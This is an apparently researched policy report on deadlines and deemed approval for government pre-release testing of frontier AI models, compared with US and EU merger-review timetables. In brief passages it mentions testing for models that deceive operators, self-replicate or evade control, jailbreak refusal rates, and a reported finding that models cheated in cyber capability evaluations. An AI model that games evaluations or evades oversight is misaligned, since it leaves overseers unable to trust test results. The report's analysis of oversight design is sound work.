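# Fixed maximum review windows and deemed approval for frontier AI testing

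## What a deadline on government testing of AI models would do

A maximum review window is a fixed limit on how many days a public body may spend examining something. When the window ends, the applicant either has an answer or may go ahead without one. Competition authorities, telecoms regulators and drug agencies have worked under such limits for decades. Several proposals from 2026 would extend them to government testing of frontier AI models, so that a developer could release a new model on a known date even if the testers had not finished.

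A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so an older frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one. Each law or programme defines the term differently. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the US National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their skill at cyber operations. California officials still have to settle which companies the state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues.

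### What the testers look for, and who they are

A pre-release evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the developer offers it to the public. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out what government testers would look for. To assess misuse, they would test whether the model makes it easier for someone to commit cybercrime or to do the biology and chemistry behind a weapon. To assess loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively constrain the system, they would test whether the model can deceive human operators, replicate without help, or adapt when people try to intervene. They would also attack the safeguards to see whether a determined user could break them. The paper included harms to society, such as manipulation and bias, though some of that testing can wait until after release.

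Testers need separate results for a model's capabilities and its safeguards, because a capable model is only as safe as the safeguards around it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports how often the models refused cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's test set, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

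Neither kind of test has a natural end. Testers can always try another line of attack, and their results may need checking before anyone can rely on them. The AI Security Institute, the British testing body, reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The British government conceded at the outset that evaluations might not establish the full extent of a model's abilities. Whether a test is unfinished on a given day depends partly on what the law or the testing agreement requires.

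In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It grew out of the Biden-era AI Safety Institute. Its first partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date to 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model could do if those safeguards failed. The agreements also cover assessment after release and allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators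 from other agencies may take part.

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. The testing agreements predate the change and use the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" that the centre's evaluations are to focus on.

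Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and also studies whether models could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. It has no power over the companies. Under its founding paper, it is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions.

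### Voluntary testing, mandatory testing and licences

The effect of a deadline depends on what the developer would have to wait for without one. In voluntary testing, the developer chooses to hand over the model and may release it whatever the testers find. American and British testing is currently voluntary, and President Trump's order adds a voluntary framework that gives the government access for up to 30 days. In this kind of testing, a deadline is part of what the developer and the government agree to. The developer knows how long its cooperation will take, and the testers can plan their work around a known period.

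Mandatory testing without a veto goes further. The law requires the developer to submit the model, and perhaps to delay release during the test, but a bad result does not by itself prohibit release. The government learns what the model can do and can warn hospitals, banks or power companies. It can also embarrass a developer that ignores a serious finding. A licence is stricter still, because release is unlawful until the authority grants permission, which it may refuse.

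California's law requires none of the three. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies have the power to verify their claims.

In *Kicking the Tires*, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier (2026) doubt that an American president could move from voluntary to compulsory testing without Congress. They see the likeliest legal basis as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which was originally meant to make industry produce what national defence needed in an emergency. The Act lets officials collect information from companies, but mainly to find weak points in the country's industrial base, and Ball and Frazier think that power is a poor fit for forcing companies to disclose a model. They propose a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before general release. If their reading is right, a binding American deadline would require a statute that first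 created a duty to submit models for testing. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented Congress with the options of keeping the voluntary approach or requiring testing of certain models before release.

### The problem a deadline addresses

If a licensing review has no deadline, the reviewer can block a release without ever refusing it. A developer can usually demand the reasons for a refusal and contest them before a court or a higher authority, but it has little to contest while the review is still open. The reviewer may be delaying because it is short of staff, because the public will blame it far more readily for a dangerous release than for a late one, or because it wants the company to fail. The developer can hardly tell these reasons apart from outside, and the model stays unreleased in each case.

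The AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its parameters. A six-month review could use up most of a developer's lead in cyber skills. It would also protect the public less than it seems to if a comparable model from elsewhere became freely available in the meantime.

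Political interference is also plausible. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, then withdrew the request in October 2026, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two former officials who said that the American centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that findings could be softened to suit the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money.

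That fear of softened findings matters for the design of a deadline. If a developer can release its model when time runs out, the rule protects it from a hostile reviewer. But a reviewer that favoured the developer could clear a dangerous model by doing nothing, and no official would have to sign the approval. Even an honest reviewer may need more time than the deadline allows. The Congressional Research Service says one possible gap in the president's voluntary framework is that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

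### The five parts of a review deadline

"Thirty days" describes very little of a deadline. Americans often call any time limit on a regulator's decision a shot clock, after the timer in basketball, and two shot clocks of the same length can work in opposite ways. Five things need settling:

1. What starts the clock. It may start when the developer submits the model, or only when the reviewer accepts that the submission is complete, which leaves room for argument about what was missing.
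2. How long it runs. This is the review window, the maximum number of days the reviewer has to finish, in calendar or working days and with or without a right to extend.
3. What pauses it. Pausing the clock is known as tolling, and the usual ground is that the reviewer is waiting for information from the applicant. An applicant can also withdraw and submit again, called refiling, which restarts the clock from zero.
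4. What happens when it expires. The default rule fixes the legal consequence if the reviewer has not decided when the window closes.
5. What either side can do afterwards. The reviewer may have power to continue testing, impose conditions or withdraw a model from the market, and the applicant may have a right of appeal.

### Day 30 with the test unfinished

Suppose a developer submits a model called Heron for testing. The law requires a licence and gives the agency 30 days to review the model, and the review has not been paused. By day 30, the testers have finished their work on cyberattacks and found no reason to stop the release, but the biology tests are only half done. The specialists are worried by some of Heron's early answers and need two more weeks to find out whether it would really help someone make a weapon or only sounds as if it would.

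Under deemed approval, the agency's silence counts as permission. On day 31 the developer holds a licence with the same force as one signed by an official, and it may release Heron that day.

The developer may also release Heron on day 31 if the law sets only a waiting period, during which the developer must not release the model. Users would notice no difference, but legally the prohibition has ended without anyone approving the release. The developer therefore has no permit to point to if someone later challenges the release, and the agency keeps any power it had to act against the model. Strictly, a law of this kind is not a licensing requirement, since the developer never needed approval.

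Under deemed refusal, silence counts as a denial instead of an approval. Heron stays unreleased, but the developer can challenge the denial before an appeal body or a court on day 31, without waiting for a decision that might never come. How useful this is depends on how fast the appeal moves and whether the judges can assess a model that the agency's own specialists have not finished assessing.

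Under the remaining rule, Heron's position does not change when day 30 passes. The agency is late, and the developer may ask a court to order it to decide. A judge who agreed might set a new date, say day 75, but would normally leave the decision to the agency, which could still refuse.

Deemed approval and deemed refusal are possible only under a licensing system, because an agency's silence can count as a decision only where the law requires one. If the law requires testing but gives the agency no veto, the deadline can only end a waiting period. In a voluntary scheme, it ends the developer's promise to wait before releasing the model.

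Now let the specialists finish on day 44 and conclude that Heron does give serious help with a biological weapon.

| Default rule | Could Heron already be public? | What the agency must do with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | Yes | Revoke a licence the developer already holds, if the law permits it |
| End of a waiting period | Yes | Use some other power, such as asking a court to stop distribution |
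| Deemed refusal | No, unless an appeal has succeeded | Defend the refusal, now with evidence |
| Court order to decide | No | Refuse the licence and give reasons |

The first two rows are less alarming if Heron runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can then switch off access. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Trump administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But if the developer published Heron's weights on day 31, other people may have had copies for almost two weeks by the time the specialists reported, and an order to the developer would not recover those copies.

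## The deadlines in current AI proposals

The American proposals of 2026 specify many periods in days, but few of these limit how long a tester may take. The president's order caps how long a developer gives the government access. Senator Mark Warner's bills set a minimum notice period before release. The main House bill puts time limits on government orders that restrict a model. Only OpenAI's blueprint, which contains no figures, provides for cases where the testers have not finished.

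### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". Developers would be able to give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before they planned to release it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partner organisations together for early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

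The 30 days therefore end when the first outside organisations receive the model, and general release comes later. The order does not set how long these partners have the model before the public does. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would get it on day 44.

The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum. A developer could offer three days of access and still be within the wording, or offer none, since the scheme is voluntary. The period is counted back from a release date that the developer chooses, not forward from an event such as delivery of a working model. The order does not provide for pauses or extensions, so if a model arrived without the software needed to run it, the testers would have no stated right to recover the lost days.

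Before testing, a developer may ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, but the order sets no deadline for the National Security Agency (NSA) to answer. A developer that waits for the answer before scheduling a release could lose more time to that wait than to the test.

The order has no default rule for day 30, and hardly needs one because the scheme is voluntary. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, so a developer can release on its planned date whatever state the tests are in. It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use it to make the agencies stop testing on day 30. The agencies keep any powers they have under other laws.

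A draft from May set the window at 90 days, some in the industry asked for 14, and the version Trump signed has 30. The AI Security Institute found that closed frontier models have a lead of four to seven months in cyber skills. Ninety days would use up between 42% and 74% of that lead, 30 days between 14% and 25%, and 14 days between 7% and 12%. These shares overstate the loss if the developer would have spent the same weeks on its own safety tests. The change from 90 days to 30 removed two-thirds of the time testers might have had. The two or three weeks that Ball and Frazier propose are closer to the industry's figure than to either of the government's.

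The agencies completed the framework in August and kept it secret. It may specify when the 30 days begin and what happens if a test overruns, but outsiders cannot check. The same month, Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about what they considered opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security. The press release on the letter, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), also criticised the "haphazard" handling of recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies already in the scheme may know the rules, but secrecy makes a fixed period harder to plan around for outsiders, such as a hospital waiting for a warning or a new developer deciding whether to take part.

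### OpenAI's blueprint

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its plan for a federal law. The company wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models, with thresholds for when later versions need another one. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the plan does not specify who would decide this.

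CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, its safeguards, and the risk that remained once the system was in use. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

OpenAI's proposal would require the evaluation to finish within a "defined statutory timeline" but doesn't suggest how long that should be. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy "without penalty". Because CAISI would have no veto, passing the deadline would only end a waiting period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the less capacity CAISI has, the less such a requirement binds developers.

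The blueprint doesn't specify when the review window starts or whether it can be paused. Suppose a developer delivers its model on time, but the version keeps crashing and CAISI loses ten days. The named causes of delay are all on the government's side, so a court might read "other constraints" as covering only similar causes, which would prevent the developer from benefiting from a delay it had caused. A broader reading would allow that benefit and give a developer with something to hide a reason to be slow. Legislators would have to choose between these readings when drafting a bill, most simply by starting the window when CAISI confirms that it has a working model.

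OpenAI also does not settle what happens to an unfinished test after release. For Heron, the imaginary model, the only complete finding on day 30 would be the reassuring one from the cyber tests. If the developer published only that finding, a reader could easily take it for a clean result. The law could prevent this by requiring the developer to list the unfinished tests and CAISI to finish them.

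Another part of the blueprint may conflict with "without penalty". OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems have undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If an unfinished CAISI test did not count, a developer that released on the deadline would lose government users until CAISI finished. That would give it a commercial reason to help CAISI finish the test. The incentive would be weaker if an evaluation by a private assessor also counted, and OpenAI wants CAISI to certify such assessors.

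### Senator Warner's notice periods

Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the first of his two bills on July 21. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists no cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. Access would include the model's weights and the software needed to run it.

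The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or one that someone could modify to do so. A new board inside NIST would develop the process for deciding what counts as a high level. The bill has no separate procedure for a developer that is unsure 22 days before its planned release whether its model qualifies, although the developer could later contest the need to enter the model in a public registry.

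The 21-day minimum applies to the developer and does not limit how long the NSA can test. The agency could continue for months, but the developer would not have to wait for it. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the bill requires neither government approval before release nor any change to the model in response to the tests, and calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

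Under Warner's July bill, even an unfinished evaluation could be useful. The bill would let critical infrastructure operators, and the companies that maintain their systems, test the model against those systems in a secure environment before release. A power company that found a weakness in its control software in the first week could start repairing it then, even if the NSA never finished its report.

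The penalty is odder because its size depends partly on how long the NSA takes. A developer that failed to give access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's security guidance. The guidance is voluntary, and the NSA has no deadline for issuing it. After 30 days without it, the developer would owe at least $3 million. The fine applies only to a breach of the access duty, so a developer that had given access on time would owe nothing even if the guidance never arrived.

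Before bringing a case, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A developer that had already published the weights could not withdraw the model.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would require access at least 45 days before release. He proposed it with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, and on September 29 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Any one senator can block that procedure, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would continue with the bill. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections.

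"At least 45 days" is again a minimum notice period, and by itself it does not require the government to finish its review by any date. It works like a maximum review window if the government cannot refuse a release, as under the July bill, because the developer can go ahead once the notice period ends. If the government could refuse, day 45 would only be the earliest possible release date, and the review might continue well beyond it.

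Warner's figure more than doubled in ten weeks, while the White House's had fallen by two-thirds. The two figures are hard to compare directly because a developer could comply with the president's order by giving a single day of access, but giving only 44 days would violate the September bill.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much larger package. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), is also dated June 2. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's main requirements included a published framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report on each new frontier model. Developers could publish the report before or at deployment, so this requirement would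 not delay deployment.

In July the two members turned one part of the draft into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill keeps the transparency report and its timing. It does not require a government test before release, so it sets no review window and no rule for what happens if a test is unfinished.

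Outside evaluation would instead follow a regular schedule. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to report on the developer's handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months. A new model could therefore come out five months before the next report. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

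The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Because this power covers models still inside the company, it could stop a release as well as undo one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, describes the FRONTIER Act as "a visibility bill at heart" that now comes with a big stick. The stick has an elaborate set of deadlines:

1. On a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent, the secretary may issue a provisional order, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.
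2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must hold one and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
4. While the provisional order is still in force, the secretary may replace it with a final order backed by written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days needs a new finding on the facts at the time.

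Under the FRONTIER Act, delay would favour the developer, because officials could not keep a model off the market by doing nothing. The secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional order was in force, so if the provisional order lapsed, no final order could follow. The secretary also could not issue a second provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. Failing to decide a hearing would have the same effect, because the secretary could not issue a final order until the hearing was decided, and the provisional order would have expired by day 45.

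Forty-five days would be more than enough for Heron's specialists, who needed only two more weeks, but the order would be hard to get. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. To be imminent, the risk must be "present or impending". Some worrying answers in a half-finished biology test might not persuade a secretary, even provisionally, that Heron posed such a risk. This procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

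One of the deadlines has no stated consequence if it is missed. A developer may apply to have an order lifted, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. If the answer is late, the order remains in force until it lapses or the secretary acts.

### The Senate negotiations

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would go further than any of these texts by letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that Reuters obtained from aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, and they had published no text by September 14.

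The draft would also place a duty of care on developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that companies were taking reasonable steps. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

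None of these accounts mentions a deadline, although one matters more when the government can block a release. The effect of a delay would depend on how the senators drafted the power. If developers could release a model unless the government objected, they could do so before testing was finished, and officials short of time might block it as a precaution. If developers had to wait for clearance, the law would in effect require a licence, and without a default outcome for late reviews, they might have no decision to challenge in court.

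The talks had stalled by September 29, the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers produce a risk report at least every six months, but set no deadline for evaluators. Developers would regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and give it their most capable models and an unredacted copy of their latest report. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report. A government agency could eventually take over the evaluator's role.

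Anthropic offered policymakers a range of enforcement options without committing to one. In the main option, a government agency would look for four kinds of violation, one of which is that the evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access to conduct a high-integrity evaluation". A rushed test would count against the developer, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint the developer could still release the model if time ran out before the test was finished.

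Neither "sufficient" nor "high-integrity" is defined, so a developer could not know in advance how many days would be enough. An evaluator could always ask for another week, and the agency would have to decide whether the request was reasonable. Anthropic suggests some limits on that discretion. The agency might have to sue to obtain any remedy, and it might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. In urgent cases it could impose a temporary remedy that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it, much like a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act.

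The remedies would often come too late to affect the model that prompted them. Anthropic lists fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. If Heron's developer released it with the biology tests half done, the developer would most likely face a fine or a hold on its next model. That could still deter a company that expects to release another model within months.

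In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft set a 72-hour limit for reporting, while the June framework had given developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Until a judge ruled, the developer could release the model, so the government would have to act quickly to stop it. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage overriding state laws.

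### The proposals side by side

Frontier AI testing in the United States was still voluntary in early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any pending bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Where a proposal's text does not settle a point, the table marks it as undefined. The entries for Warner's bills follow the July text, except for the 45-day period.

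| Proposal | What starts the clock | Length | Pauses | If time runs out | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Undefined; counts back from planned release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days of access | Undefined | Undefined, but the developer may release because testing is voluntary | Agencies keep their other legal powers; further testing undefined |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Developer may deploy "without penalty" | Developer publishes findings; completion of the test undefined |
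| Warner's bills | Counts back from release | At least 21 days' notice in July, 45 in September; no maximum for the NSA | Undefined | Developer may release | NSA may issue voluntary guidance at any time |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders only | Developer receives the order | 45 days at most, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Undefined | Restriction lapses | New provisional order only on materially different facts |
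| Senate negotiators' draft | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Developer may challenge a block in federal court |
| Anthropic's June framework | No clock | "Sufficient" time, undefined | Not applicable | Too little time for the evaluator may count as a violation | Fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on existing models |

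## Waiting periods and automatic clearance in merger review

Decades ago, merger law settled much of what the AI proposals leave undefined. Companies planning a large merger must notify a competition authority and then wait while it reviews the deal under a deadline. If the deadline passes in the United States, the ban on completing the deal ends without anyone having approved the deal, whereas European law treats the deal as cleared. The companies can merge the next day in either case, but the American authorities keep far more power to act afterwards.

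### The American waiting period

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce American merger law. Before 1976, companies could complete a merger before either agency had examined it properly, and customers could pay higher prices while the government challenged the merger in court. Even when the government proved a merger was illegal, judges often would not undo it, according to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which makes companies notify both agencies of large deals and wait before closing them. The basic threshold for notification was $126.4 million in 2025.

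*Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code sets the wait at 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash for their shares. The wait normally starts when the agencies receive completed forms from both companies. A company that cannot complete its form can still start the wait by explaining what is missing, but the agencies can ask a court to extend the wait if the gaps are substantial. In 2025, the maximum penalty for closing too early was $53,088 a day. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because two of them had taken control of parts of the third's business during the wait.

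The agencies may end the wait early ("early termination") if a deal looks harmless. If it looks worrying, the agency handling the case may issue a "second request" for further documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after they have complied, or 10 days in a cash offer. Only a federal court can extend the wait after that.

The 30-day limit therefore covers only the initial review. The length of the second stage depends largely on how much information the agency requests and how quickly the companies provide it. But a company can complain about an excessive request to a senior official outside the case. Significant American merger investigations averaged 11.3 months in the year to September 2023, according to JD Supra's *DAMITT Q3 2023* (2023). The law firm Akin (2026) reports that reviews with a second request have since become shorter.

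Companies often give the agencies extra time voluntarily. Suppose the staff have one question left on day 29. Under the Act, they can keep the deal on hold only by issuing a second request, which could delay the deal by months. The buyer may prefer to withdraw and refile its notification, which lawyers call "pull-and-refile". This turns the 30 days into 60, according to the National Law Review. Later, companies may sign a timing agreement, promising not to close for an agreed period after complying with the second request. They hope to use that period to persuade the agency not to sue.

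Companies agree to these delays because an agency that runs out of time can sue to block the merger. CAISI would have much less to bargain with under OpenAI's blueprint, which would let a developer release "without penalty" if the centre missed its deadline. Without the threat of a lawsuit, a developer might still grant a few more days to protect its reputation or its government contracts.

### Why the end of the wait is not approval

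Under the Act, an agency's failure to act during the waiting period does not prevent it from challenging the merger "at any time" afterward. During the waiting period, the agencies investigate the merger and, if they object, ask a federal court to stop it, but they do not grant approval.

In August 2021, during a surge of filings, the FTC (2021) announced in a blog post that it had begun sending form letters to companies whose deals it could not fully investigate in time. It told them that the investigation remained open, that it might later find the deal unlawful, and that they would be closing "at their own risk". In a press release, the FTC added that it might try to undo a completed deal. Companies that received no letter could not treat its absence as a finding that their deal was lawful.

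The letters did not change the law. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Now Sending Warning Letters When It Does Not Finish Merger Reviews* (2021) told clients that challenges after closing had been extremely rare and that a letter did not by itself make one more likely. A critic in RealClearMarkets' *The Harmful Death of Modern Merger Review* (2021) thought the threat to unwind completed deals was already worrying investors. Both could be right, because a lender may take a legal risk more seriously once the FTC has put it in writing. White & Case's *Federal Trade Commission's Pre-Consummation Warning Letters Signal New Risk* reported that the FTC had declined to say how many letters it had sent, so the number of reviews it failed to finish is hard to establish.

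The annual figures from the FTC and Department of Justice cover the period around the surge. Fiscal years end on September 30, and the percentages exclude filings for which the agencies could not have issued a second request.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Early terminations granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% | 1,107 of 1,507 requested |
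| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 of 1,133 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 of 2,124 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 of 1,345 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 of 780 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 of 858 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 of 911 |

Filings more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, while second requests rose by only 38%. The extra deals may have been mostly harmless, or the staff may have let through some that they would have examined in a quieter year. It is impossible to tell which from these figures, though the letters are an admission that some investigations were unfinished.

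Harmless deals also took longer. The agencies suspended early termination of waiting periods in February 2021 and called the suspension temporary, but the law firm Davis Polk (2021) noted that it was still in force more than six months later. They granted none of the 780 requests in 2023, when filings had fallen below their 2019 level, so the surge in filings cannot be the whole explanation. Most of these companies had to wait at least the full 30 days. An AI developer could likewise have to wait out the full review window even if CAISI could finish testing its model in ten days.

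In 2025, the agencies opened initial investigations into only 9.7% of eligible deals, and 2.1% received a second request. Among deals worth more than $10 billion, four of 19 received one. Thirty days is workable partly because officials can set most filings aside after a brief look. Frontier testing would have few such easy cases, because the law would apply only to unusually capable models.

A quick review also depends on what the companies submit at the start. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer form, partly to spot problems within the first 30 days. A federal court struck it down a year later. The agencies went back to accepting the old form while they appealed, although they consider it inadequate for modern mergers.

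### Automatic clearance in the European Union

Under EU Merger Regulation 139/2004, companies may not complete a large merger until the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has cleared it or the deadline for a decision has passed (European Union, 2004). Companies that complete a merger before then risk a fine of up to 10% of their turnover.

The first phase lasts 25 working days, starting on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification. It extends to 35 days if a member state asks to take over the case or if the companies offer commitments, such as selling a factory, to remove a competition problem. By the end of this phase the Commission must clear the merger or, if it has "serious doubts", open an in-depth investigation.

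The second phase lasts 90 working days, or 105 if the companies offer commitments on or after day 55. The Commission can add up to 20 more with the companies' agreement. If every extension applied, the two phases together would take 160 working days, about 32 weeks. The clock can also stop if a company's fault forces the Commission to demand information by formal decision or order an inspection. In *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation* (2017), Christopher Cook, a lawyer who represents merging companies, found that by 2016 second phases routinely took 125 working days or more, and few if any finished within the basic 90.

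If the Commission misses either deadline, Article 10(6) treats the merger as cleared, which is known as deemed approval. Officials with doubts can avoid this by opening the second phase on the last day of the first, much as American officials can issue a second request on day 30. Either law would have given Heron's specialists the two weeks they needed, but President Trump's order has no second stage.

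A European clearance is difficult to take back. The Commission may revoke one if it rested on incorrect information for which a company was responsible, if a company obtained it by deceit, or if the companies broke an obligation attached to it. The grounds do not include an honest mistake by the Commission or evidence that emerges after the clearance. The regulation also refers to revoking decisions that the Commission "took", so a clearance that took effect because the Commission did not decide in time might not be revocable, even for deceit. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the Commission has revoked only one clearance for incorrect information or deceit, in the 1999 merger of the drug companies Sanofi and Synthélabo. It cleared that merger again, with conditions, after a second review.

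If an American-style agency learned on day 44 that Heron helped with biological weapons, it could take the finding to court. Under rules copied from the EU, an agency with the same finding could revoke the licence only if the developer had given false information or broken a condition. A deemed-approval law for AI would need to make new evidence of danger a ground for revocation.

Under another provision of the same regulation, a missed deadline can transfer a case to a member state instead of clearing the merger. This applies when the member state has asked to take over part of the case and the Commission has opened an in-depth investigation. If the Commission has neither decided on the request nor begun preparing remedies within 65 working days of notification, despite a reminder, the case passes to the member state. An AI law could similarly pass an unfinished test to a second evaluator,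 provided that one existed with the necessary staff and security clearances.

### Talks before the clock starts

The European review period starts only when the notification is complete, and the Commission has considerable discretion over what counts as complete. Companies therefore send drafts and answer questions, sometimes for months, before they formally notify. According to Chambers, the first phase is equally short however complicated the merger is, so the Commission does much of its work during these talks.

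Cook estimated their length by counting the days from a merger's public announcement to its formal notification. For ordinary first-phase cases, the average rose from 53 days in 2000 to 112 in 2016. For cases under the simplified procedure, meant for mergers unlikely to cause problems, it rose from 46 days in 2005 to 65 in 2016. For mergers that went to a second phase, it rose from 54 days in the early 1990s to 127 between 2011 and 2016, and the total time from announcement to decision rose from 206 days to 337.

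The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Cook's method counts time when a company was in no hurry to notify, but misses confidential talks before the announcement. He also left out waits of five days or less and waits of more than 300 days. A decade later, the lawyers Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, estimated that the talks take perhaps a week or two under the simplified procedure and many months in complex cases. Their shorter figure for simple cases does not show that the Commission has become faster, because it covers only the talks.

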